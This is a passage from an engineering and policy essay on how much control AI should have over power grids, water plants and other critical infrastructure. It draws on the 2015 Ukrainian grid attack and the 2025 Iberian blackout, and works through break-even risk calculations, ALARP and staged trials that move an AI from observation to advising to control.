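On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour of one another and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, reconstructs the attack. The intruders emailed infected Office documents, stole passwords, and used them to enter the control networks through remote connections that apparently required no second proof of identity. They then opened circuit breakers with the companies' own control software. They also wiped computers, ruined communication devices at substations, and flooded one company's call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. The US government blames Russian state hackers, according to CISA's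 *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

Staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, which warns that utilities more dependent on automation may not be able to do the same. One company had lost 30 substations for about three hours. If a crew needed 45 minutes to reach a substation and close its breakers, restoring all 30 in that time would take

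$$\frac{30 \times 0.75}{3} = 7.5,$$

or eight crews. A company that had cut its field staff to two crews would need more than 11 hours, however skilled they were. Geer's cheap analogue option therefore has a running cost in wages, even if the switches themselves are paid for.

The attack on Ukraine's power companies is the best single piece of evidence for keeping manual control, but it supports only part of the argument. It involved no AI, so it isn't evidence about learned controllers. SANS and E-ISAC suggest that the three companies attracted the attackers because their breakers could be opened remotely by automated systems. A second login check might have stopped the intruders, and the companies could have added one without giving up remote control. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because only a small share of customers lost power, and not for long, though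 the three companies were still running their networks under constraints two months later. Restarting a whole national grid by hand would be much harder.

### Conventional control fails too

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The following March, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators in Spain that cut their output quickly or disconnected.

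Generators can help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. When voltage rises too far, protective equipment disconnects a generator to prevent damage. If that generator was absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises further and the next one disconnects. In the Iberian blackout, this cascade took 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*.

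ENTSO-E does not list AI among the causes of the blackout. Somebody may have been using a learned forecast or trading program that day, but the listed factors explain the collapse without one. The blackout therefore shows that conventional automation and experienced staff are not safe by default. Blackouts can also kill people, as in Galicia, where three members of one family reportedly died from the fumes of a generator they were using during the outage.

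The 2025 Iberian blackout was a failure of conventional control, but it does not show that AI would have done better. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first blackout in the continental European grid to involve a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage. A controller trained on that grid's history would have had no example of such an event, and learned controllers are least reliable in situations missing from their training data. The report's recommendations rely on technology that grid operators can already deploy. When a known, testable fix exists, the failure of conventional control is mostly an argument for installing it.

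### Do solar and wind power need faster control?

Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics, so they don't automatically add to the stored energy that slows a fall in frequency. On a 50 Hz grid whose machines store four seconds' worth of full output, a sudden loss of 5% of supply would bring the frequency down to 49 Hz in 3.2 seconds, or in 1.6 seconds with half as much stored energy. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, took the Iberian blackout as a sign that grids with a lot of renewable power are becoming harder to manage.

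This rules out a person in the loop, but it doesn't require a learned controller. Grid batteries already follow fixed rules that turn a measured frequency into a power output, and in Britain one such service has to deliver its full response within a second. Engineers can read and test these rules. A faster controller also needs good data. Digital Substation reports that investigators had too few high-speed grid measurements to fully reconstruct the oscillations in Spain. A learned controller that relied on those instruments would have had the same gaps in its data.

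Coordination is a stronger argument for putting AI in the loop than speed is. Settings that are sensible for each of 100,000 inverters may interact badly when all of them respond at once, and a learned controller might find better combinations than engineers can. So far researchers have shown this benefit mainly in simulation. As with cooling plants, a utility could get part of the benefit by using AI offline to find better settings and loading them into the inverters as fixed rules.

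### Do defenders need AI's speed?

In Booz Allen's test, the AI model was acting inside the control zone after just over 16 minutes, so a security team that takes an hour to respond would have been too late to stop it. Geer anticipated this in 2016, when programs in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that software would soon do defensive work that had required human experts. He says defenders can either outspend attackers on algorithms or divide systems up so that no attack spreads far. He fears that if recovery is instant and automatic, nobody will be able to stop it.

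Defenders can use AI's speed without giving it control of the process. The fastest useful response to an intruder is usually to cut a connection, which doesn't require control of valves or setpoints. Suppose the water company lets an AI disconnect the plant from the office network, and the AI does so by mistake once a month. Each mistake means a few hours of extra work for the staff if the PLCs can keep the tank filled by themselves, but it could interrupt the water supply if the pumps depend on a schedule from the office. The objection therefore holds for network defence, but only at plants that can run on their own, which is what Bochman wanted.

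### The cost of doing without

Any ban gives up benefits, and people who favour restriction should count them. The documented savings come from cooling plants and process units that kept their conventional limits and safety equipment. Those plants didn't depend on the AI to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument for restriction is not a reason to remove it from them.

Keeping AI out could mean giving up much larger benefits on the grid. Suppose a learned controller let a grid operator keep one 400-megawatt gas power station switched off for an extra 1,000 hours a year. At about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that would avoid roughly 150,000 tonnes a year. If the controller also prevented a blackout, it would save lives. These would be good reasons to accept some risk, but they are hypothetical, as there is no public evidence of a measured saving of lives or emissions from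 a learned controller running a live grid. Supporters of AI can't fairly demand proof of harm while offering no proof of benefits on this scale, and opponents can't fairly dismiss those benefits just because nobody has yet run the trial.

An AI with less authority can still provide some of the benefit. For example, it could save fuel by advising on the next day's generation schedule while conventional equipment handles all real-time control.

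### Where AI begins

A rule against "AI" would be hard to apply. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that vendors are embedding AI in plants' supervision and control systems. One vendor is adding an assistant that draws symbols for operators' screens and is prototyping machine learning to detect faults. A ban on products that contain AI would cover the drawing assistant but would have allowed MCAS, the software that followed fixed rules when it pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX.

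A rule that keeps AI out of control loops should rest on properties an engineer can check: whether the controller's behaviour came from data, whether it can change after commissioning, whether an engineer can read the logic and predict what it will do, whether anything outside the plant can send it commands, and how much authority it has. A PID controller whose gains came from a statistical fit would pass, because the gains are fixed and the formula is readable, while a controller that retrains every night would fail. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a small fixed network with two inputs, whose whole range of outputs an engineer could plot on a single chart. These should be judged individually, but they don't justify allowing controllers that clearly fail.

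Operators would have to ask these questions again before each software update, because an update can add AI that nobody at the plant chose.

### Are existing standards enough?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that companies following ISA/IEC 62443, the main international standards for securing industrial control systems, "should have little risk from embedded AI". The standards rely on segmentation, so an embedded AI cannot connect to an outside server unless the operator has approved the connection.

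Reynolds is right about connections, and his answer would have helped in Ukraine, where a firewall let the intruders operate remotely. But the standards cover security, and isolation doesn't correct a bad model. His answer also depends on companies following the standards, which is hard at plants with old equipment, as John Strand told The IT Nerd. An IBM survey quoted by Food Engineering found that 13% of organisations had suffered breaches involving their AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls. The breaches were in business systems, not plants, but they suggest that organisations often don't follow good rules.

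### Should visibility come first?

Robert M. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, wants plants to have monitoring and proper testing in place before they adopt AI, and to keep the ability to run without it. Lee runs Dragos and co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC analysis of the Ukrainian attack. He doesn't oppose AI in plants, and reports that some companies are already exploring AI agents in battery, solar and wind farms. He objects that boards and investors are pushing adoption faster than engineers can test it, at plants where nobody records enough to work out why something went wrong. He also asks what a plant would do if its AI supplier disappeared overnight after a fall in the market.

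Lee reports that companies with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with an industry average of 42. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it probably also have larger security teams, so visibility probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two blackouts are better evidence for his point. The Iberian investigators lacked measurements of the oscillations, and the investigators in Ukraine had no recordings of network traffic from the attack.

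Visibility addresses the concern about diagnosis but does little for reliability, because operators can use a complete log of a learned controller's decisions to explain an overflow only after it happens. Lee's conditions are best seen as a minimum for any plant that adopts AI, and many plants without AI don't yet meet them.

### The version that survives

A narrower rule withstands these objections. No function whose failure could be catastrophic should depend on a component that learned its behaviour, or that takes commands from outside the plant, unless a simpler, independent mechanism can take over in time and staff have recently shown that it works. The rule holds even though people and ordinary automation also fail, because it covers any connected controller, with or without AI, and requires a tested backup.

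The rule keeps learned controllers out of safety systems and denies AI standing permission to rewrite control logic, because in either case the AI could disable the backup that is supposed to take over from it. The rule is strictest for the grid. A chemical plant can often shut down safely when its controller malfunctions, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout that the controller is meant to prevent. A learned controller that stabilises a grid within seconds would therefore need a proven controller that could replace it within a fraction of a second and keep the power on.

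The rule still allows an AI to advise operators, study records or change the town tank's setpoint within a narrow band, as long as the PLC and the float switch would prevent an overflow without the AI. It also gives no reason to remove a well-guarded AI from an office's cooling system. Removing AI would not protect a utility whose ordinary PLCs are on the public internet, or one that has too few people left to close its breakers by hand.

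## How should the benefits be weighed against the new risks?

An operator with a tested, independent backup still has to decide whether the AI's benefit justifies the risk it adds. The operator should measure that benefit against the best conventional alternative, separately for each level of authority the AI might be given. CISA notes that AI may need extra hardware, software and security equipment, and the operator should subtract those costs from any savings.

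### A break-even rule

Let $B$ be the yearly benefit of the AI over the best alternative, after its running costs. Let $L$ be the loss in the worst accident it could cause, and $p$ the amount by which it raises the yearly probability of that accident. On average the AI is worth having if $B > pL$, which means

$$p < \frac{B}{L}.$$

Conventional control also fails, so $p$ is only how much the AI raises the probability of the accident. If the AI made the accident less likely, $p$ would be negative and the AI would pass easily. The rule leaves out smaller accidents, so the operator should subtract their expected cost from $B$.

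Two invented cases show how much the limit varies. In one, an AI that runs an office building's chillers saves $200,000 a year, and its worst failure would cost $2 million. In the other, an AI that switches lines in and out of service on a regional grid saves $20 million a year, and its worst failure is a blackout costing $10 billion.

| | Office chillers | Regional grid |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable added probability, $B/L$ | 10% a year | 0.2% a year |
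| Fault-free running needed with no fallback | 30 years | 1,500 years |
| The same, with an independent fallback that fails 1 time in 100 | About 4 months | 15 years |
| The same, if 5% of the AI's faults also disable the fallback | 1.8 years | 89 years |

The last three rows use the 3/T rule: one year without a dangerous fault shows only that such faults occur less than about three times a year. If a fallback stops 99 in 100 of them, accidents occur at most 0.03 times a year. That is well below the chillers' limit of 10% but 15 times the grid's limit, so the grid operator would need about 15 years without a dangerous fault. Those years could be spread across systems, such as 15 regions for one year each, but only if the regions face different conditions. If some faults also disable the fallback, one year without a dangerous fault is not enough to show that even the chillers meet their limit.

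This calculation uses a cautious estimate of three faults a year. With a mid-range estimate of one, the grid would need only five years. The fallback also needs about 300 successful trials to support its failure rate of 1 in 100.

Comparing the AI with a different alternative can reverse the answer. Suppose the chillers' $200,000 saving was measured against neglected controls, and good standard rules would achieve two-thirds of it, as they did in the Oak Ridge tests. The AI is then worth only about $67,000 a year, and its limit falls from 10% to 3.3%, barely above the 3% that can be shown with one fault-free year. On the grid, suppose an AI that only advises operators would save $15 million of the $20 million. Direct control then adds $5 million a year and most of the risk. Its limit is 0.05%, so the operator would need 60 fault-free years instead of 15.

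### Who bears the loss

A company that applies this rule for itself will count only its own losses. Suppose the grid operator keeps the whole $20 million saving but would bear 5% of the blackout's cost, or $500 million, in repairs, fines and compensation. Its own limit is

$$\frac{\$20\text{ million}}{\$500\text{ million}} = 4\% \text{ a year},$$

which is 20 times the public limit. At that level of risk, the expected loss would be $400 million a year. Other people would bear $380 million of it so that the operator could save $20 million.

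The gap is smaller if a regulator makes the operator share the saving with its customers. An operator that kept half the saving would accept a risk of only 2%. Making the operator liable for more of the damage also helps, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so any harm beyond that costs it nothing. Whoever approves the AI should therefore count the whole loss rather than rely on the operator's own calculation.

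In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, already tells inspectors of hazardous sites to consider risks to people outside the site. If a safety measure moves some of the risk onto other people, inspectors must deduct that risk from the measure's benefit.

### Where averages mislead

The rule needs a probability, and for AI nobody has a good way to get one. A report quoted by MeriTalk states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Using a best guess instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose engineers think the grid AI adds 0.02% a year, a tenth of the limit, but accept a one in ten chance that the true figure is 2%. If their guess is right, the AI gains $18 million a year on average. If the higher figure is right, it loses $180 million. Weighted together, the result is

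$$0.9 \times 18 - 0.1 \times 180 = -1.8,$$

a loss of $1.8 million a year. The unlikely case decides the matter because the possible loss is so large.

Adding up each site's risk separately also understates the total when the sites share a model. Suppose a company has 50 pumping stations and two repair crews, and each repair takes a day. If the stations fail at different times, the company loses 50 station-days of service. If one bad update stops them all at once, the last repairs finish on day 25 and the company loses 650 station-days, 13 times as many. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a similar problem at an electricity company that buys all its remote substation controllers from one supplier. After an attack on all of them, the company might not have enough staff to replace them.

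Attackers don't behave like random faults. Fifteen fault-free years are weak evidence of safety against an attack that nobody has yet tried, and a successful AI may become a more attractive target as more of the grid relies on it. An attacker can also disable the fallback first, as the intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant might have done. The fallback's 1 in 100 failure rate then no longer applies. Idaho National Laboratory therefore assumes from the start that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network.

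Good years also can't make up for deaths or bankruptcy, but averages treat them as if they could. Under the break-even rule, doubling the saving doubles the acceptable probability of a fatal accident, with no upper limit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) makes this objection to relying on costs and benefits alone and sets guideline ceilings on risk. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public, almost regardless of the benefit. The ceiling for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is 1 in 5,000 a year.

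The grid's break-even limit of 0.2%, or 1 in 500, is ten times HSE's ceiling of 1 in 5,000. HSE based that ceiling on industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different risks. Deaths from a blackout would be scattered, so the comparison is rough. But if a grid AI's worst failure could kill 50 people, a good average return would not be enough to justify using it.

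### Starting from the consequence

When nobody can estimate a probability, engineers can start with the harm. Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) does this in four phases, which the water company could apply to its tank as follows.

1. Engineers and security staff list the physical events that would cripple the company, and keep those that someone could cause through its computers. One might be an empty tank during a large fire.
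2. They map everything the event depends on, including suppliers and subcontractors. They restrict access to the map, because it would be an excellent guide for an intruder.
3. They plan the attack as an intruder would, and note which documents, devices and logins it requires and where each is easiest to get.
4. They look for a protection that makes the event impossible through computers alone. The laboratory's example is a float switch that cuts the pump's power when a tank is too full. If there is no such protection, they plan how to detect the attack, contain it and recover.

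In the first phase, the team scores each event from 0 to 5 on six criteria and multiplies each score by a weight. Freeman and colleagues work through a real accident at a new power station. A power cut disabled the control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. The damage and lost income came to $42 million. In their example, the area affected, the length of the outage and the number of systems hit each have a weight of 3. Confidence in the restored system and safety each have a weight of 2, and cost has a weight of 1. In that order, the total is

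$$3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38$$

out of a possible 70, or 54%. This percentage measures severity, so it should not be read as a probability.

With the same weights, an accident that killed several workers but interrupted no service could score only 16 out of 70, or 23%. Raising the weight on safety to 3, the usual maximum, would increase the score only to 28%. A team should therefore consider deaths separately, perhaps using HSE's ceilings. The cost criterion counts only the organisation's own loss, with the top score for bankruptcy, so harm to the public affects the score only through the safety criterion and the number of customers cut off.

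The team can usefully ask what would happen if the AI sent the worst command its permissions allow, and it can answer without agreeing on how likely that command is. The method is less useful for deciding how much protection is enough, because engineers can imagine a catastrophe at almost any plant. HSE warns that basing decisions on worst cases can lead people to overestimate risks and spend more on protection than it is worth. The laboratory itself recommends a cost-benefit analysis before a company makes changes based on the method.

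Cyber process-hazard analysis is closer to what chemical plants already do. In an ordinary hazard analysis, a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high or too low. In the cyber version, the team also asks whether an intruder or faulty software could cause that deviation, and whether the same cause could disable the protection against it. The team includes people from operations, engineering, IT and safety, who record each scenario's severity and likelihood. With an AI in the control loop, they could add a scenario in which it requests the highest or lowest value it is permitted to send. They would still be guessing at the likelihood of the AI's own faults, but the discussion might reveal that the AI and the protection share a sensor, which nobody had noticed.

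### As low as reasonably practicable

Even an AI that passes the break-even rule may carry more risk than it needs to. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, it would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five people bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

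Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is less strict than ALARP. Suppose an AI at a chemical plant could cause an explosion with deaths and damage valued at £500 million. A second, independent shut-off valve would lower the yearly probability of an explosion by 1 in 10,000, a benefit worth £50,000 a year, but would cost £75,000 a year. Under ordinary analysis, the company would not install the valve. Under ALARP, it must install the valve unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which would be difficult here. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but the larger the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before a company can reject a safety measure.

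HSE expects companies using a new technology with no established good practice to follow existing practice where it applies, and then consider whether they can do more. A plant adding AI would therefore start with the safeguards it would need without AI, such as a separate safety system.

Some lawyers and ministers think the test is too strict. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a court in Quantum v Baker called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law, and a 2025 taskforce on nuclear regulation wanted to replace it with a test of what is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. As an example of excessive caution, it cited a target for public radiation exposure from nuclear sites of 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person in the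 UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources. The government also wants reactors built faster, so it has a reason to favour a looser test. HSE is separately reviewing its ALARP advice to inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind its risk ceilings.

### How much authority to give

The table below suggests the highest level of authority that an operator could defend for each combination of four factors.

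- **Consequence** is the worst result if the AI, or someone using its login, sent the worst command it could and nothing stopped it. Minor means discomfort or wasted money. Serious means damaged equipment or a local loss of service. Catastrophic means deaths or a regional failure.
- **Time** is whether a person could notice, diagnose and act before the harm.
- **Fallback** is whether a simpler mechanism, which shares no sensor, software or network with the AI, has recently worked in a test.
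- **Connection** is whether the AI needs a path into the plant from outside. An AI that runs on site, or receives data through a one-way link, does not.

| Consequence | Time for a person? | Independent fallback? | No path in | Path in needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Either | Yes | Move actuators | Change setpoints |
| Minor | Yes | No | Change setpoints | Change setpoints |
| Minor | No | No | Change setpoints | Advise |
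| Serious | Yes | Yes | Move actuators | Change setpoints |
| Serious | No | Yes | Change setpoints | Advise |
| Serious | Either | No | Advise | Advise |
| Catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Change setpoints | Advise |
| Catastrophic | No | Yes | Advise | Advise |
| Catastrophic | Either | No | Advise | Advise |

The table leaves out permission to rewrite control logic, though an AI can still draft code for engineers to review, test and load themselves.

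These are judgements, and a sensible engineer might move some entries by one level. A proven fallback that acts within a fraction of a second could justify giving the AI more authority over a fast process, but only with as much evidence as the grid calculation requires. The AI for the office chillers, which runs from the cloud with the old controller as a fallback, would be allowed to change setpoints. The grid AI could at most send a switching plan for conventional software to check and carry out, and only if the AI ran on the grid operator's own computers and its staff had time to intervene.

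The float switch in the town's tank prevents an overflow but does nothing if the AI lets the tank run dry. That harm has no independent fallback, so the AI should only advise. A second float switch near the bottom, which opens a separate filling valve, would provide one. The AI could then change setpoints, even from outside the plant. An operator who dislikes the table's answer can often get a different one by modifying the plant in this way.

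### From observation to control

The level in the table is where a trial may end. To collect 15 fault-free years on a live grid, an operator would have to run the AI before knowing it was safe. Observation solves part of this problem. The AI reads live data and records the commands it would have sent, but nobody carries them out. Thirty regions observed for six months would provide 15 system-years at almost no risk, though all from the same half of one year.

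CISA recommends testing before the trial, first on simple simulations and then on realistic equipment outside the live plant, including real controllers. The trial could then go through these stages.

| Stage | What the AI does | Reason to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records commands that nobody carries out | Every season covered without a dangerous command |
| Advise | Suggests actions that operators accept or reject | Operators understand the advice, and the measured saving is worth having |
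| Limited control | Changes setpoints in a narrow band, on alternate days with the old controller | The saving holds up and every switch to the fallback works |
| Full agreed authority | Works up to the level in the table | |

Each stage can hide faults that the next one reveals. During observation, the old controller still runs the plant, so an AI whose commands would slowly drain the tank never has to respond to the falling level they would have caused. A good record during observation therefore can't justify going straight to full authority. Yokogawa and ENEOS also moved in steps at Yokkaichi.

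Before the trial starts, the operator should write down the conditions for returning the AI to an advisory role, because a team that wants to protect a success will find reasons to continue. The AI should go back to advising the same day if the fallback fails a test, or if the AI breaks a limit by more than an agreed margin or sends a command that nobody can explain. CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, which lets staff tell its commands from an operator's when they investigate. If the saving falls below the figure used in the break-even calculation, the operator should redo the calculation and perhaps switch the AI off, even if nothing has gone wrong.

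The AI should go back to observation whenever its model is updated or the plant undergoes a major change. But if a supplier updates the model every month and each version needs a month of observation, the AI will never control anything. To avoid this, the operator would have to agree with the supplier to keep one version for a year or more, apart from urgent security fixes, and accept missing some improvements.
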